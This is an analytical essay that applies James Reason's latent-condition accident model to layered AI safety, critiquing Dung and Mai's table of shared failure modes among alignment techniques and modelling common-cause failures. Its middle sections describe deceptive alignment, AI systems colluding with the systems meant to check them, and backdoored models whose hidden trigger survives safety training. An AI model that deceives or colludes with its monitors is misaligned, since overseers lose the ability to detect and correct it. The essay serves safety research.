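# Organizational Latent Conditions in Analyses of AI Catastrophe

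## What latent conditions are in Reason's accident model

A latent condition is a weakness that earlier decisions by managers, designers or regulators have left in a hazardous operation. It exists before any accident begins, sometimes for years, and can weaken safeguards or provoke errors. The British psychologist James Reason developed the idea between the late 1980s and 2000, mostly with reactors, ferries, aircraft and hospitals in mind. He contrasted it with the active failure, an unsafe act or malfunction that happens close to the time of the accident and has an immediate effect. Most people know his account through the Swiss cheese model, which pictures safeguards as slices of cheese standing one behind another and an accident as a path through holes that line up.

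Researchers and companies that write about AI catastrophe, meaning harm on a very large scale from advanced AI systems, use the same picture. Their slices, or layers, are safeguards such as safety training, output filters, monitoring of the model's behaviour and isolated test environments. Engineers call this approach defence in depth. If one layer fails, another should still prevent the harm. How much protection the layers give together depends on whether they are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not change the probability that another fails. If they are, the small probabilities that each layer fails multiply into a very small probability that all of them fail. A common cause, which is a single condition that makes several layers more likely to fail at once, removes much of that protection.

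When several safeguards are weak at once, decisions by senior managers are an obvious place to look for a common cause. A manager who cuts three weeks from a testing schedule may leave the filter poorly tested, the monitoring unfinished and the test environment badly isolated. Reason's account was largely about such decisions, but the Swiss cheese picture leaves them out, so a writer can borrow the slices and holes without asking where the holes came from.

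### From a management decision to an accident

Reason studied slips in daily life, such as the time he spooned cat food into his teapot, before he turned to organizations. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how his work developed through the disasters of the 1980s, whose investigators increasingly wrote about management as well as operators. In 1987, on a napkin in a pub, the engineer John Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes and Reason added the holes. Wreathall brought the concept of defence in depth from the nuclear industry, where designers place cooling systems, automatic responses to pressure and temperature, and sealed spaces between a fault and a catastrophe. Reason extended the concept from hardware to people and organizations.

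*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) is the first full statement of the model for a scientific audience. Reason draws on five disasters: the chemical release at Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the reactor explosion at Chernobyl, the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise at Zeebrugge and the fire at King's Cross underground station in London. Official inquiries into Zeebrugge and King's Cross had found that the people on the spot inherited defects created by poor design, conflicting goals and bad management. Reason generalizes from this by describing any productive system as five elements, one behind the other, and following a fallible decision through them.

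Reason's model begins with the decision makers, who include the system's architects as well as its senior executives. They set goals for production and safety, and divide money, equipment, people and time between the two. Reason thinks these goals are compatible in the long run but conflict in the short run, when production tends to take priority. Money spent on output has fairly certain results, while money spent on safety may show no result for a long time, since chance plays a large part in whether an accident happens. Executives also get good news about output quickly and clearly, whereas information about safety is mostly negative, intermittent and often deceptive until something terrible occurs. When they do hear bad news, they can blame it on operator carelessness and point to the safety devices they have already installed. Reason is describing production pressure, the pressure inside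 an organization to meet schedule, output or cost targets, which can arise even without a rival company.

Line managers then carry out the decision in their departments, where it causes different problems. Operations ends up with too few staff, poor scheduling or inadequate procedures. A training department teaches the wrong skills, maintenance staff do shoddy work, and a purchasing department buys defective equipment.

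These deficiencies produce what Reason calls preconditions, the states in which people and machines begin the job, such as high workload, time pressure, ignorance of how the system works, or a wrong sense of where the hazards are. Bad training can produce several of these preconditions, and a single precondition like undue time pressure can come from bad scheduling, procedures or maintenance. Reason borrows a distinction between types and tokens. Deficient training is a general type of failure, and each particular confusion it causes is a token. Correcting the type removes a whole class of tokens, while preventing one unsafe act from recurring removes only that one.

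People working under such preconditions commit unsafe acts, most of which do no damage because defences prevent it. An accident requires several factors to combine into what Reason calls a trajectory of opportunity through the defences. Some of these factors are latent conditions in the organization or the defences, and others are local triggers. People could and should anticipate some of the triggers, but Reason thinks it virtually impossible to foresee them all.

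The Zeebrugge capsizing illustrates most of the sequence. Management pressed hard for a tight docking schedule at Dover, and the crew was undermanned and overworked. The active failure was leaving harbour with the bow doors open. The ship was also nose-down because an unusually high tide had coincided with unsuitable docking facilities. An investigation that identified only the open doors would have found a true cause but provided a poor basis for preventing another capsizing.

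Reason supports the claim that operators are seldom the main source of trouble with one set of figures, from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. The institute analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. It classed 52% as human performance problems and 33% as design deficiencies. Within the human performance group, deficient procedures or documentation made up 43%, lack of knowledge or training 18% and failure to follow procedures 16%. Reason concludes that operators initiated only about 8% of all root causes, which is roughly 16% of 52%. The figure supports him less firmly than he suggests, because it comes from one industry over two years and depends on how the causes are classified. Counting lack of knowledge as a management failure assumes that management is responsible for training.

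In 1990, Reason compared latent conditions to "resident pathogens", disease agents that a body carries until some outside stress lets them do harm. Accidents become more likely as a system accumulates these conditions, and people in higher positions can create more of them. Reason wrote that the metaphor's terms were "still unacceptably vague". He also acknowledged that the idea would have no value for prevention if investigators could identify latent conditions only after each accident. He believed that they could be assessed in advance, given adequate access to the organization and knowledge of the system.

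### Errors provoked and holes left open

Ten years later, Reason's *Human error* (2000), published in the *British Medical Journal*, gave doctors a shorter version. He writes that holes in defences arise from active failures and latent conditions, and that nearly all adverse events involve both. Latent conditions have two kinds of bad effect.

Latent conditions can provoke errors in the workplace. Reason's examples are time pressure, understaffing, inadequate equipment, fatigue and inexperience. Such conditions cause harm through someone's mistake, as when a hospital manager leaves a ward short of nurses and a tired nurse makes an error.

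Latent conditions can also create long-lasting holes or weaknesses in the defences. Reason's examples are untrustworthy alarms and indicators, unworkable procedures, and deficiencies in design and construction. In these cases nobody at the front line has to do anything wrong. Reason developed the idea of this direct route in stages. A 1993 version of his diagram has a separate arrow from management decisions directly to the defences. Larouzee and Le Coze connect this arrow with his reading of accident reports such as the one on the space shuttle Challenger, whose crew committed no unsafe act.

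Reason first used the terms "latent errors" and "latent failures", then changed to "latent conditions" on Wreathall's advice, because a decision can leave a weakness without being an error. In the 2000 article, Reason says that such decisions may be mistaken but need not be. Calling a testing schedule or a staffing level a latent condition therefore does not accuse anyone of negligence. Every strategic decision about limited resources can leave weaknesses somewhere, and the task is to find them before they combine with something else.

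The line between active failures and latent conditions is not always clear, even in Reason's own work. In 2000 he presents Chernobyl as a case of active failure, in which operators violated plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. But in his 1990 paper he notes that the test plan required them to switch off the emergency core cooling system, and that they disabled the remaining defences later, while improvising with an unstable reactor. Because somebody wrote that plan beforehand, switching off the cooling system counts as either an operator's act or the result of an earlier decision, depending on how far back the investigator goes.

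Reason also varied his list of the people who create latent conditions. In 1990 he included designers, executives, managers, maintenance staff and regulators. In 2000 he named designers, builders, procedure writers and top management. *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (Reason, 1997) treats regulators as people who can help, because most effective remedies concern working conditions, which technical managers and regulators control more than psychologists do.

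In the 1990 paper, Reason also argues that elaborate defences in depth make a system opaque to the people who control it, because they end up watching indicators from a distance. He doubts that more engineering can cure problems that come from the organization. People tend to overlook this when they use the model to argue for more safeguards. His 1997 book has a chapter titled "Dangerous defences".

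### HFACS and its four levels

Reason's model gave investigators a general way to think about accidents but little guidance for analysing a particular one. Scott Shappell, of the Civil Aviation Medical Institute in the United States, and Doug Wiegmann, of the University of Illinois, were among those who complained that it did not help investigators apply the idea of slices and holes to a real event. They developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) for US Navy and Marine Corps aviation, where some form of human error was a primary cause in about 80% of flight accidents. An investigator using HFACS works upwards through four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organizational influences. In its established form, HFACS has 19 categories of cause across these levels.

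The levels follow Reason's elements of production closely, with one exception.

| Element in Reason's 1990 paper | What goes wrong there | Nearest HFACS level |
|---|---|---|
| Decision makers | Fallible decisions on goals and resources | Organizational influences |
| Line management | Too few staff, poor scheduling, weak training | Unsafe supervision |
| Preconditions | Time pressure, high workload, ignorance of the system | Preconditions for unsafe acts |
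| Productive activities | Errors and violations | Unsafe acts |
| Defences | Missing, weak or disabled safeguards | None |

HFACS has a top level for organizational influences, so readers can see when an investigator has left it blank. However, the whole system is designed to explain unsafe acts. It therefore suits the first of Reason's two effects, the provoked error, much better than the second, the lasting hole that a designer or executive can leave in a safeguard without an operator's involvement. An investigator can also tick "organizational influences" without saying which safeguard they weakened.

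### The full model and the popular picture

Reason published at least five versions of the diagram between 1990 and 2000, and they differ in what they show. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, compares two from the 1997 book. The elaborated drawing (also on the book's cover) has a row of failing barriers along the top and a triangle underneath, which contains unsafe acts, then local workplace factors, then organizational factors. Causal paths lead up from the organization through the workplace and the unsafe act to the barriers, and another path leads from latent conditions to the barriers without passing through any operator. The streamlined drawing has only slices with holes. Some holes are labeled as due to active failures and others as due to latent conditions, but the drawing doesn't show where either came from.

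The 2000 article has the simplest drawing of all, with only slices, an arrow, and the words "hazards" at one end and "losses" at the other. Rob Lee, then head of Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, had suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese in the early 1990s, and Reason used it for medical readers who knew little about accident research. His text explains active failures and latent conditions, but a reader who sees only the drawing, on a conference slide for instance, misses that explanation.

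Thomas Perneger, a physician and researcher at the Geneva university hospitals, tested how people interpret the 2000 drawing. For *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005), he showed it without its labels to people at a health care conference and on the internet, and analysed the answers of the 85 who said they knew the model well. Most understood the slices, with 72% ticking "a barrier that protects patients from harm". Only 33% ticked "a latent error" as a meaning of the holes, and only 20% ticked "an unsafe act". When asked how to make the system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and 32% chose adding a slice. Perneger recruited volunteers and had not validated his questionnaire, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, two thirds of these respondents, who were mostly quality management professionals, did not connect the holes with latent conditions. Perneger also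 observes that the 2000 drawing looks like the 1997 version with the causal pathways removed.

### Whether the holes are random and independent

The best-known objection to the model is that it treats accidents as bad luck. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer with an accident theory of her own, wrote in 2011 that the model treats the barriers as independent and leaves the alignment of the holes partly to chance. In the same passage, which Larouzee and Le Coze quote, she calls it a restatement of H. W. Heinrich's 1931 domino theory, in which each event causes the next. Sidney Dekker, a prominent safety theorist, argued in 2006 that static pictures of this kind rest on the assumption that parts are separable, subsystems are independent and causes are linear. Safety staff who think that way check the quality of each component and overlook the system as a whole.

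Such readings are still current. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* groups Reason's model with Heinrich's dominoes as a "chain-of-event" model. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) want AI developers to learn from the organizational causes of past disasters, but in *Unsafe at any AUC* they dismiss the Swiss cheese model in a parenthesis as an older model "in which failure is assumed to be random". They cite no text of Reason's for this. Perneger, who wants to improve the model rather than reject it, also writes that the holes open and close at random and that harm follows when they align by chance.

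Randomness and independence are separate claims, and Reason's wording bears on them differently.

Reason's 2000 article is easy to misread on randomness. He writes that the holes are continually opening, shutting and moving, and that an accident can happen when they "momentarily line up". A reader could understandably infer that chance moves them, though Reason does not say so. Shortly before, he writes that mishaps, "far from being random", tend to fall into recurrent patterns. That phrase gives his defenders only weak support, since it concerns errors that recur whoever is on duty, not the alignment of holes. The 1990 paper is more explicit and does give chance a role. Reason speaks of stochastic factors in accidents, and his local triggers include the unusually cold night before the Challenger launch and the high tide at Zeebrugge. But he attributes the weaknesses that such triggers expose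 to decisions, not chance. The parenthesis in *Unsafe at any AUC* therefore describes at most half of his view.

The layers can be independent even if every hole has an organizational cause. A purchasing department may buy a bad alarm while a training department, for unrelated reasons, neglects an emergency drill. Both holes originate in management, but neither makes the other more likely. The layers are dependent only if the same condition affects several of them. The 1990 paper partly supports such dependence, since one type of failure, such as deficient training, can produce many different tokens. *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) contains the clearest statement of it. Safety culture means the shared attitudes and habits that decide how an organization weighs safety against its other aims. Reason argues that culture, because it is pervasive, is uniquely suited to "creating and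 sustaining the co-linear gaps in defences-in-depth", meaning the aligned holes through which an accident has to pass. This makes culture a common cause of the holes, so anyone who accepts the claim cannot treat the layers as independent.

Neither the 1990 paper nor the 2000 article states that layers fail independently. But the 2000 article also contains nothing as plain as the sentence on culture, and Larouzee and Le Coze write that, to the best of their knowledge, all the published criticism concerns that version alone.

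Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist of industrial disasters, has written the most combative defence of the model. He points out that in a row of dominoes each fall is sufficient to cause the next, whereas in Reason's model each barrier failure is necessary for the accident but not sufficient, because the next barrier is expected to hold. This refutes the comparison with Heinrich's dominoes. On independence, Hopkins concedes more than his tone suggests. He writes that if barriers were independent, the chance that all would fail together would be exceedingly small. In his account, major accidents happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place were not, and the search for the reason leads to organizational causes, "possibly a small number of such causes". He adds in a footnote that barriers are often not fully independent, that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest,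 and that this is not the model's fault. He is right about that, but the streamlined drawing does not show that barriers can depend on each other. Hopkins was also writing for a volume in Reason's honour, and he argues from the fuller 1997 drawing.

In reply, Larouzee and Le Coze show that Leveson mistakes the unsafe act for the last event in the model, when the last event is the accident. They count the model as systemic because it includes senior decision makers. They also suggest that some criticism has scientific or commercial motives, in a field where reputations and consulting contracts depend on having a newer model. Such motives may exist, but they have no bearing on whether the criticism is right. Larouzee and Le Coze do not answer the sentence about independent barriers.

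A case from Leveson's own work suggests that she and Reason are close on this point. Marais and Leveson, in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, describe an Air Force system with a relief valve against excess pressure and a second valve as backup. When an operator gave the command to open the primary valve, the indicator lights came on but the valve stayed shut. The operator had no reason to use the backup, and the system exploded. Investigators found that the designers had wired the lights to show that power was reaching the valve, not that the valve had moved. Because the operator relied on these lights to decide whether to use the backup, they would have defeated it each time the primary valve stuck with its power on. Marais and Leveson add that the engineers were so confident in the redundancy that they saw no need to examine the wiring. They offer the case as a warning against relying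 on redundancy, but it is also a textbook latent condition, of the kind Reason lists in 2000 as untrustworthy alarms and indicators.

The criticism therefore applies to the popular picture but mostly not to Reason's texts. A drawing of the slices with no explanation gives readers no reason to doubt that the layers fail independently. Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and overemphasize latent conditions. In 1997 Reason worried that attention had shifted too far towards causes remote in time and place from the accident, and in 2004 a group of transport researchers complained that investigations in his name could become a "witch-hunt for the latent offenders". Almost any disaster can be blamed on culture or commercial pressure after it happens, but this explains something only if a causal path connects the culture or pressure to a safeguard that failed.

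### Four questions for any analysis of AI risk

Four questions help to establish how much of the model an author, a company or a legislator has taken over.

1. **Which organizational factors does it name?** Production pressure, understaffing, a weak safety culture and poor internal reporting are different things with different remedies. A general remark that institutions matter names none of them.

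2. **Does it treat them as one more layer, a separate risk, background, or a cause of holes?** If safety culture is one slice among others, a bad culture costs the developer one slice and leaves the rest intact. If organizational failure is a separate risk, it sits on a list beside misuse or loss of control and has no stated effect on the safeguards against either. As background, it sets the scene and then drops out of the analysis. Only the last treatment is Reason's: the organization's decisions open or widen holes in the other layers.

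3. **Does it trace a factor to a particular hole?** An analysis that does so can say, for example, that a fixed release date shortened the testing of a filter, and that the filter then let through what it should have stopped. Without such a path, nobody can check the claim or repair the weakness.

4. **What does it assume about independence?** An author may assert it, deny it, or multiply the failure probabilities of the layers without comment, which amounts to asserting it. Where an author does admit that layers can fail together, the common cause may be technical, such as a weakness that several safeguards share because they rest on similar models, or it may be organizational, such as one budget or one deadline behind all of them.

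## Alignment techniques as layers: Dung and Mai's analysis of shared failures

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2026, first posted as a preprint in October 2025), Leonard Dung (Ruhr University Bochum) and Florian Mai (University of Bonn) ask whether the main techniques for making AI systems safe would fail independently of one another. They note that researchers used to look for a single solution to alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do not cause harm, but now speak more often of defence in depth. They agree with this change because no single technique is reliable enough when a failure could be catastrophic.

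Dung and Mai describe the layers and holes in Reason's model but leave out latent conditions. The two main works they cite for the model, Reason's 2000 article and Larouzee and Le Coze's review, both explain latent conditions, though.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai cover only methods that try to make the system itself safe through training and design. They leave out monitoring, safety testing and governance controls, which limit the harm that an imperfectly safe system can do. They also "abstract away from the integrated sociotechnical nature of safety", meaning the people and institutions around the technology, to keep the analysis focused. Seven techniques remain:

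- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce the outputs that human raters prefer.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses an AI model, working from written principles, in place of some or all of the raters.
- In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger model will outperform its teacher.
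- In AI debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, uses the combined work to train a stronger system, and repeats the cycle.
- Representation engineering finds the patterns of activity inside a model that go with concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.
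- Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains observations and answers questions with explicit uncertainty but pursues no goals.

A failure mode, in Dung and Mai's definition, is a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Some failure modes affect only one technique. Debate, for instance, depends on truth being easier to argue for than falsehood. Dung and Mai concentrate on seven general ones, because a condition that defeats many techniques can defeat them together:

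- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the safety tax, which is the cost in money, time or performance of making a system safe.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Early in its development, a model acquires a strong tendency towards deceptive alignment, which means behaving as if it shared its developers' goals when it does not.
- AI systems collude, including systems whose job is to check one another.
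- Narrow training, for example on writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- What a model learns in alignment training generalizes dangerously, so that it behaves well in training and badly in new situations.

In the table below, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique prone to the failure mode. An asterisk marks an entry in their table that their written analysis contradicts.

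| Technique | Safety tax | Extreme capabilities | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AI debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
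| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear* | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no* | no* | no | no | yes |

Dung and Mai filled in these entries by argument and ran no experiments. Some of the arguments are short and convincing. For example, RLHF takes its training signal directly from people, so the model has no second AI system to collude with. Others are guesses by analogy, such as marking RLAIF as prone to emergent misalignment because it resembles RLHF. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment worked mainly with OpenAI models, and outsiders do not know whether OpenAI used RLAIF to train them.

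Dung and Mai also apply different standards from row to row. They give RLHF a "yes" for emergent misalignment because it does not inherently prevent the problem, but they give representation engineering a "no" because developers could probably use it to guard against the problem. They give debate a "no" for early deception based on proofs that honest strategies succeed under idealized assumptions. But they also call collusion a clear failure mode of debate, and two deceptive debaters who colluded would presumably not expose each other.

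The contradictions between table and text affect Dung and Mai's conclusion that Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure modes. In the table, representation engineering has only two, the same as iterated amplification. According to the text, iterated amplification may also be prone to deception and collusion, which would give it four. The text also calls extreme capabilities a failure mode of Scientist AI, where the table has "unclear". The table and the detailed analysis both treat dangerous generalization as a key weakness of representation engineering, but according to the discussion at the end, the technique is not prone to it.

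A "yes" in the table also doesn't indicate how likely any of the seven conditions is, and two techniques that share a failure mode can still fail on different occasions. The table can therefore show where to look for correlated failures, but not how strong the correlation is.

### The arithmetic of independence and common causes

Dung and Mai use a simple calculation to show why overlapping failures matter. A single technique that fails with probability 0.01 leaves a 0.01 chance of disaster. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1 to the tenth power, or 1 in 10 billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance stays at 0.1, ten times higher than with the single better technique. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which uses the same multiplication rule for independent layers,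 complains that for generative AI "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

Real safeguards fall between the two extremes, and Dung and Mai give no formula for that range. A simple one follows from assuming a common cause. Suppose that a company is in a bad organizational condition, such as a rushed release schedule, with probability *q*. In that condition, each of its *n* layers fails with probability *a*. Otherwise, each fails with a lower probability *b*. Suppose also that the layers fail independently within each condition.

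In the bad condition, all the layers fail together with probability *aⁿ*. In the good condition they do so with probability *bⁿ*. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives the overall probability *P* that every layer fails:

$$P = q\,a^n + (1-q)\,b^n$$

Suppose a hypothetical company has a 10% chance of being in the bad condition (*q* = 0.1). Each of its five layers (*n* = 5) fails 55% of the time in the bad condition (*a* = 0.55) and 5% of the time otherwise (*b* = 0.05). Each layer then fails 10% of the time on average, since 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.10. An analyst who knew only this average and assumed independence would put the probability of all five failing at 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. The true probability is about 0.0050, roughly 500 times higher. When all five layers fail, the probability that the company was in the bad condition exceeds 99.9%.

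*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives the exact probability that two layers fail together as the product of their failure probabilities plus a term for the correlation. In the example, the correlation between any two layers is only 0.25, and two layers fail together about three times as often as they would if their failures were independent. With five layers, the factor is 500. An audit that tested the layers in pairs might therefore find the correlation tolerable and still badly underestimate the risk that the whole stack fails.

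| Change to the example | Probability that all layers fail |
|---|---|
| None (five layers) | 0.0050 |
| Add a sixth layer of the same kind | 0.0028 |
| Halve the probability of the bad condition | 0.0025 |
| Add a sixth layer that the condition does not affect and that always fails 10% of the time | 0.0005 |

Improving the organization therefore does slightly more here than building another safeguard of the same kind. This ranking depends on the numbers, because another such layer multiplies the result by roughly *a*. If *a* were 0.4, the extra layer would do more than halving *q*. The formula also leaves out the resources each option requires. A more robust conclusion is that layers exposed to the common cause add protection slowly. In this example, the company would need 16 of them to get below 0.00001, the figure for five independent layers. A layer that the condition doesn't affect,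 perhaps one run by another organization, adds far more protection. Dung and Mai reach the same view about research, arguing that a technique with unusual failure modes can deserve priority over a more reliable one that fails along with the rest.

Engineers in other fields are used to this kind of calculation. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, treats the simpler case of two barriers and a cause that defeats both. This corresponds to setting *a* to 1. When the barriers' own failure probabilities are small, even a comparatively unlikely common cause can account for most of the probability that both fail. According to the textbook chapter *Common-Cause Failures*, analysts of nuclear power plants have considered such failures since the early 1970s, and *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA* (2024) reports that they are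 often among the largest contributors to a plant's risk.

Nuclear risk analysts have also included organizational factors in their calculations. *The work process analysis model (WPAM)* (Davoudian, Wu and Apostolakis, 1994) starts from the combinations of failures that would together cause an accident and recalculates their probabilities based on those factors. Dung and Mai write that, to their knowledge, nobody before them had given shared failure modes among AI safety techniques a dedicated treatment. Reactor analysts had begun to study the equivalent problem in their own field decades earlier.

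### The safety tax as an organizational cause

Dung and Mai set aside the sociotechnical side of safety, but their first failure mode is unwillingness or inability to pay the safety tax. They argue that the higher the tax, the stronger the incentive to proceed without paying it. Their extreme example is a rule against building AI more capable than the systems of 2010. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but the rule would fail because many developers would have strong reasons to break it.

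The other six failure modes are conditions under which a technique may fail even though a developer uses it. In this one, the developer will not accept the safety tax and so never uses the technique. The stack is then missing a whole slice, whereas the other failure modes correspond to holes in slices. The developer's decision is a latent condition in Reason's sense.

Dung and Mai explain why particular layers might be left out. Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so decision makers would have reason to choose something else. Iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task, which is very expensive. Dung and Mai write that private companies are unlikely to accept such drawbacks because they risk falling behind. Publicly funded projects might accept them if they had enough resources.

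Dung and Mai's analysis is thinner for the techniques that companies already use. They mark RLHF "no" in the safety tax column because it makes models more helpful as well as safer, so companies want it anyway. This explains why a company would adopt RLHF, but not how well it will carry it out. As Dung and Mai note, RLHF depends on raters who can recognize good performance. A manager who halves the time raters spend on each answer weakens the technique without abandoning it. If the same manager also cuts the checks on the AI evaluator in RLAIF, one budget decision weakens two layers that Dung and Mai mark as unaffected by the safety tax.

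The formula can show the effect of missing layers. Suppose that in the bad condition the company drops two of its five layers altogether. The remaining three fail together more often than all five would, so the overall probability of joint failure rises from 0.0050 to about 0.017. An analyst who counted the layers in the company's safety plan would miss this change, because the plan would still list five.

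### Whether incentives select layers that fail together

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization all have a low safety tax, but all three are prone to five of the remaining six failure modes, and only RLHF avoids the sixth, collusion. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the fact that all three fit the way companies already build large models. Companies pretrain a model on huge amounts of data, fine-tune it on examples and then train it further on feedback. A weakness in this process, such as a tendency to deceive that emerges early, affects every technique that depends on the process. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on such techniques carries high risk.

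The table only partly supports the further inference that commercial incentives lead companies to choose layers that tend to fail together. If companies adopt whatever techniques are cheap, and the cheap techniques fail together, then competition would weaken the whole stack without anyone deciding to weaken it.

Representation engineering is a counterexample to this pattern. Dung and Mai's table lists no safety tax for it, and in their detailed analysis they describe it as needing few resources, with no evidence of a significant loss in performance. Yet it shares only two failure modes with the other techniques with a low safety tax. In their discussion, Dung and Mai move it to a group with a "moderate" safety tax, which makes the pattern look more consistent than it is in their table.

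The three techniques that do fit the pattern all train a model on judgments or labels from a supervisor, and they differ mainly in who the supervisor is. They would therefore share failure modes whatever they cost. Debate, as researchers now envisage it, would cost more than RLAIF but is prone to five of the same six conditions, which is another reason to doubt that cost explains the overlap. In this small sample, dependence on the usual training process predicts overlap better than cost does.

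A weaker form of the inference still holds. According to the table, a developer who combined all four techniques with a low safety tax would still have no protection against early deception or dangerous generalization, because all four are prone to both. Adding debate would cover early deception, if debate works. Only Scientist AI is free of dangerous generalization, and its safety tax is high. It also needs a new architecture and training method, so it may not combine with the others, although Dung and Mai think it might serve as a separate guardrail around another system. A company that rejects every technique that departs from its usual training process therefore ends up with at least two failure modes that all its layers share.

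Whether companies choose techniques by cost is a separate, empirical question. Dung and Mai observe that RLHF has become a default ingredient and that nobody has built a state-of-the-art system with iterated amplification. Both observations fit selection by cost, but they also fit the simpler explanation that some techniques work at the current scale and others remain proposals. Evidence of selection by cost would have to come from companies' internal decisions, such as a record of managers rejecting a working safeguard because it delayed a release.

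### Measured correlations between AI systems

Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain" and ask for empirical research on shared failures. They stress that they examined only a sample of techniques and failure modes, and that the methods they left out, such as monitoring, are promising because they are so different. One experiment they cite comes close to a direct test of shared failures. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to have a hidden behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger. The behaviour could survive RLHF, fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training combined.

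Most of the other relevant evidence concerns errors that different AI models share. These errors matter for layered safety because RLAIF and many filters and monitors rely on one model to judge another. If both models make the same mistakes, the judging model will miss the errors that the developer needs it to catch.

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models on one leaderboard both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. On the other leaderboard the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

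Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. AI judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In tests of weak-to-strong generalization, the researchers trained strong models on the labels of weaker ones and found that the strong model gained less when the two were more similar.

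The highest correlation comes from forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is loose. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because an event nobody could foresee makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction.

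These three studies looked at exam questions and predictions rather than safeguards, and the models they tested are now old. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards and found that they did not fail independently, but that much of the overlap arose because some cases were harder than others for any safeguard. They also point out that adding a layer still helps when failures are correlated, though less than it would if they were independent.

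Someone could object that correlations measured in ordinary use are little evidence of how layers would fail against an intelligent opponent, whether a person or a deceptive AI system. Failures that would seldom coincide by chance can coincide because the opponent looks for a way to cause them together. Earlier reliability research, which Alotaibi and Ahmed cite, treats the opponent as the common cause of such failures. The objection limits what we can infer from average failure rates, but shared failure modes still matter because an opponent who finds one weakness common to five similar layers has less work to do than one who needs five separate weaknesses.

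Some correlated technical failures begin with a management decision. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software development in which generative models write the code, defend it and test it. If all three models come from the same family, their failures correlate, and no stage is well placed to catch some defects. The paper argues that defence in depth relies on independence between the stages. A company that buys one model for every stage because it is cheaper or easier to manage gives up part of that independence.

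The instructions that developers receive can have a similar effect. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later criticized Reason's model, found that programs people had written separately did not fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 programs on a million test cases and counted 429 cases in which at least two programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures resulted from parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard. An ambiguous specification is a clear example of a latent condition. Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in groups of three and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and more than two thirds of the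 groups did not fail at all.

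## Layered safeguards in the International AI Safety Report and in company safety plans

Dung and Mai left out filters, monitoring and governance, which many developers count among their layers. The International AI Safety Report covers all three. Governments commissioned it after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominate experts to advise the writers, who summarize research for policymakers without recommending specific policies. Four publications in the series, from May 2024 to February 2026, describe defence in depth but differ on whether the layers must be independent.

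### The word "independent" in four editions

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) calls defence in depth a practical strategy because no existing method can give even a partial guarantee of safety. The key points of its mitigation chapter describe the strategy as "layering multiple risk mitigation measures" and do not mention independence.

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) includes independence in its definition of defence in depth. Its table of risk management practices defines the term as "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", so that if one layer fails, the others still work.

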